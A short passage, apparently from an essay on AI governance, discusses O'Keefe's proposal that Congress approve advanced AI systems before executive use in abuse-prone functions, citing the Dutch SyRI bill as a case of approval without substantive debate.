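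O'Keefe proposes that Congress should approve advanced AI systems before the executive uses them in the functions most open to abuse. This would give judges a statute to examine and claimants a chance to sue before anyone depended on the system. The value of this approval would depend on how carefully legislators examined what they were approving, and the Dutch parliament passed the SyRI bill without debating its substance.
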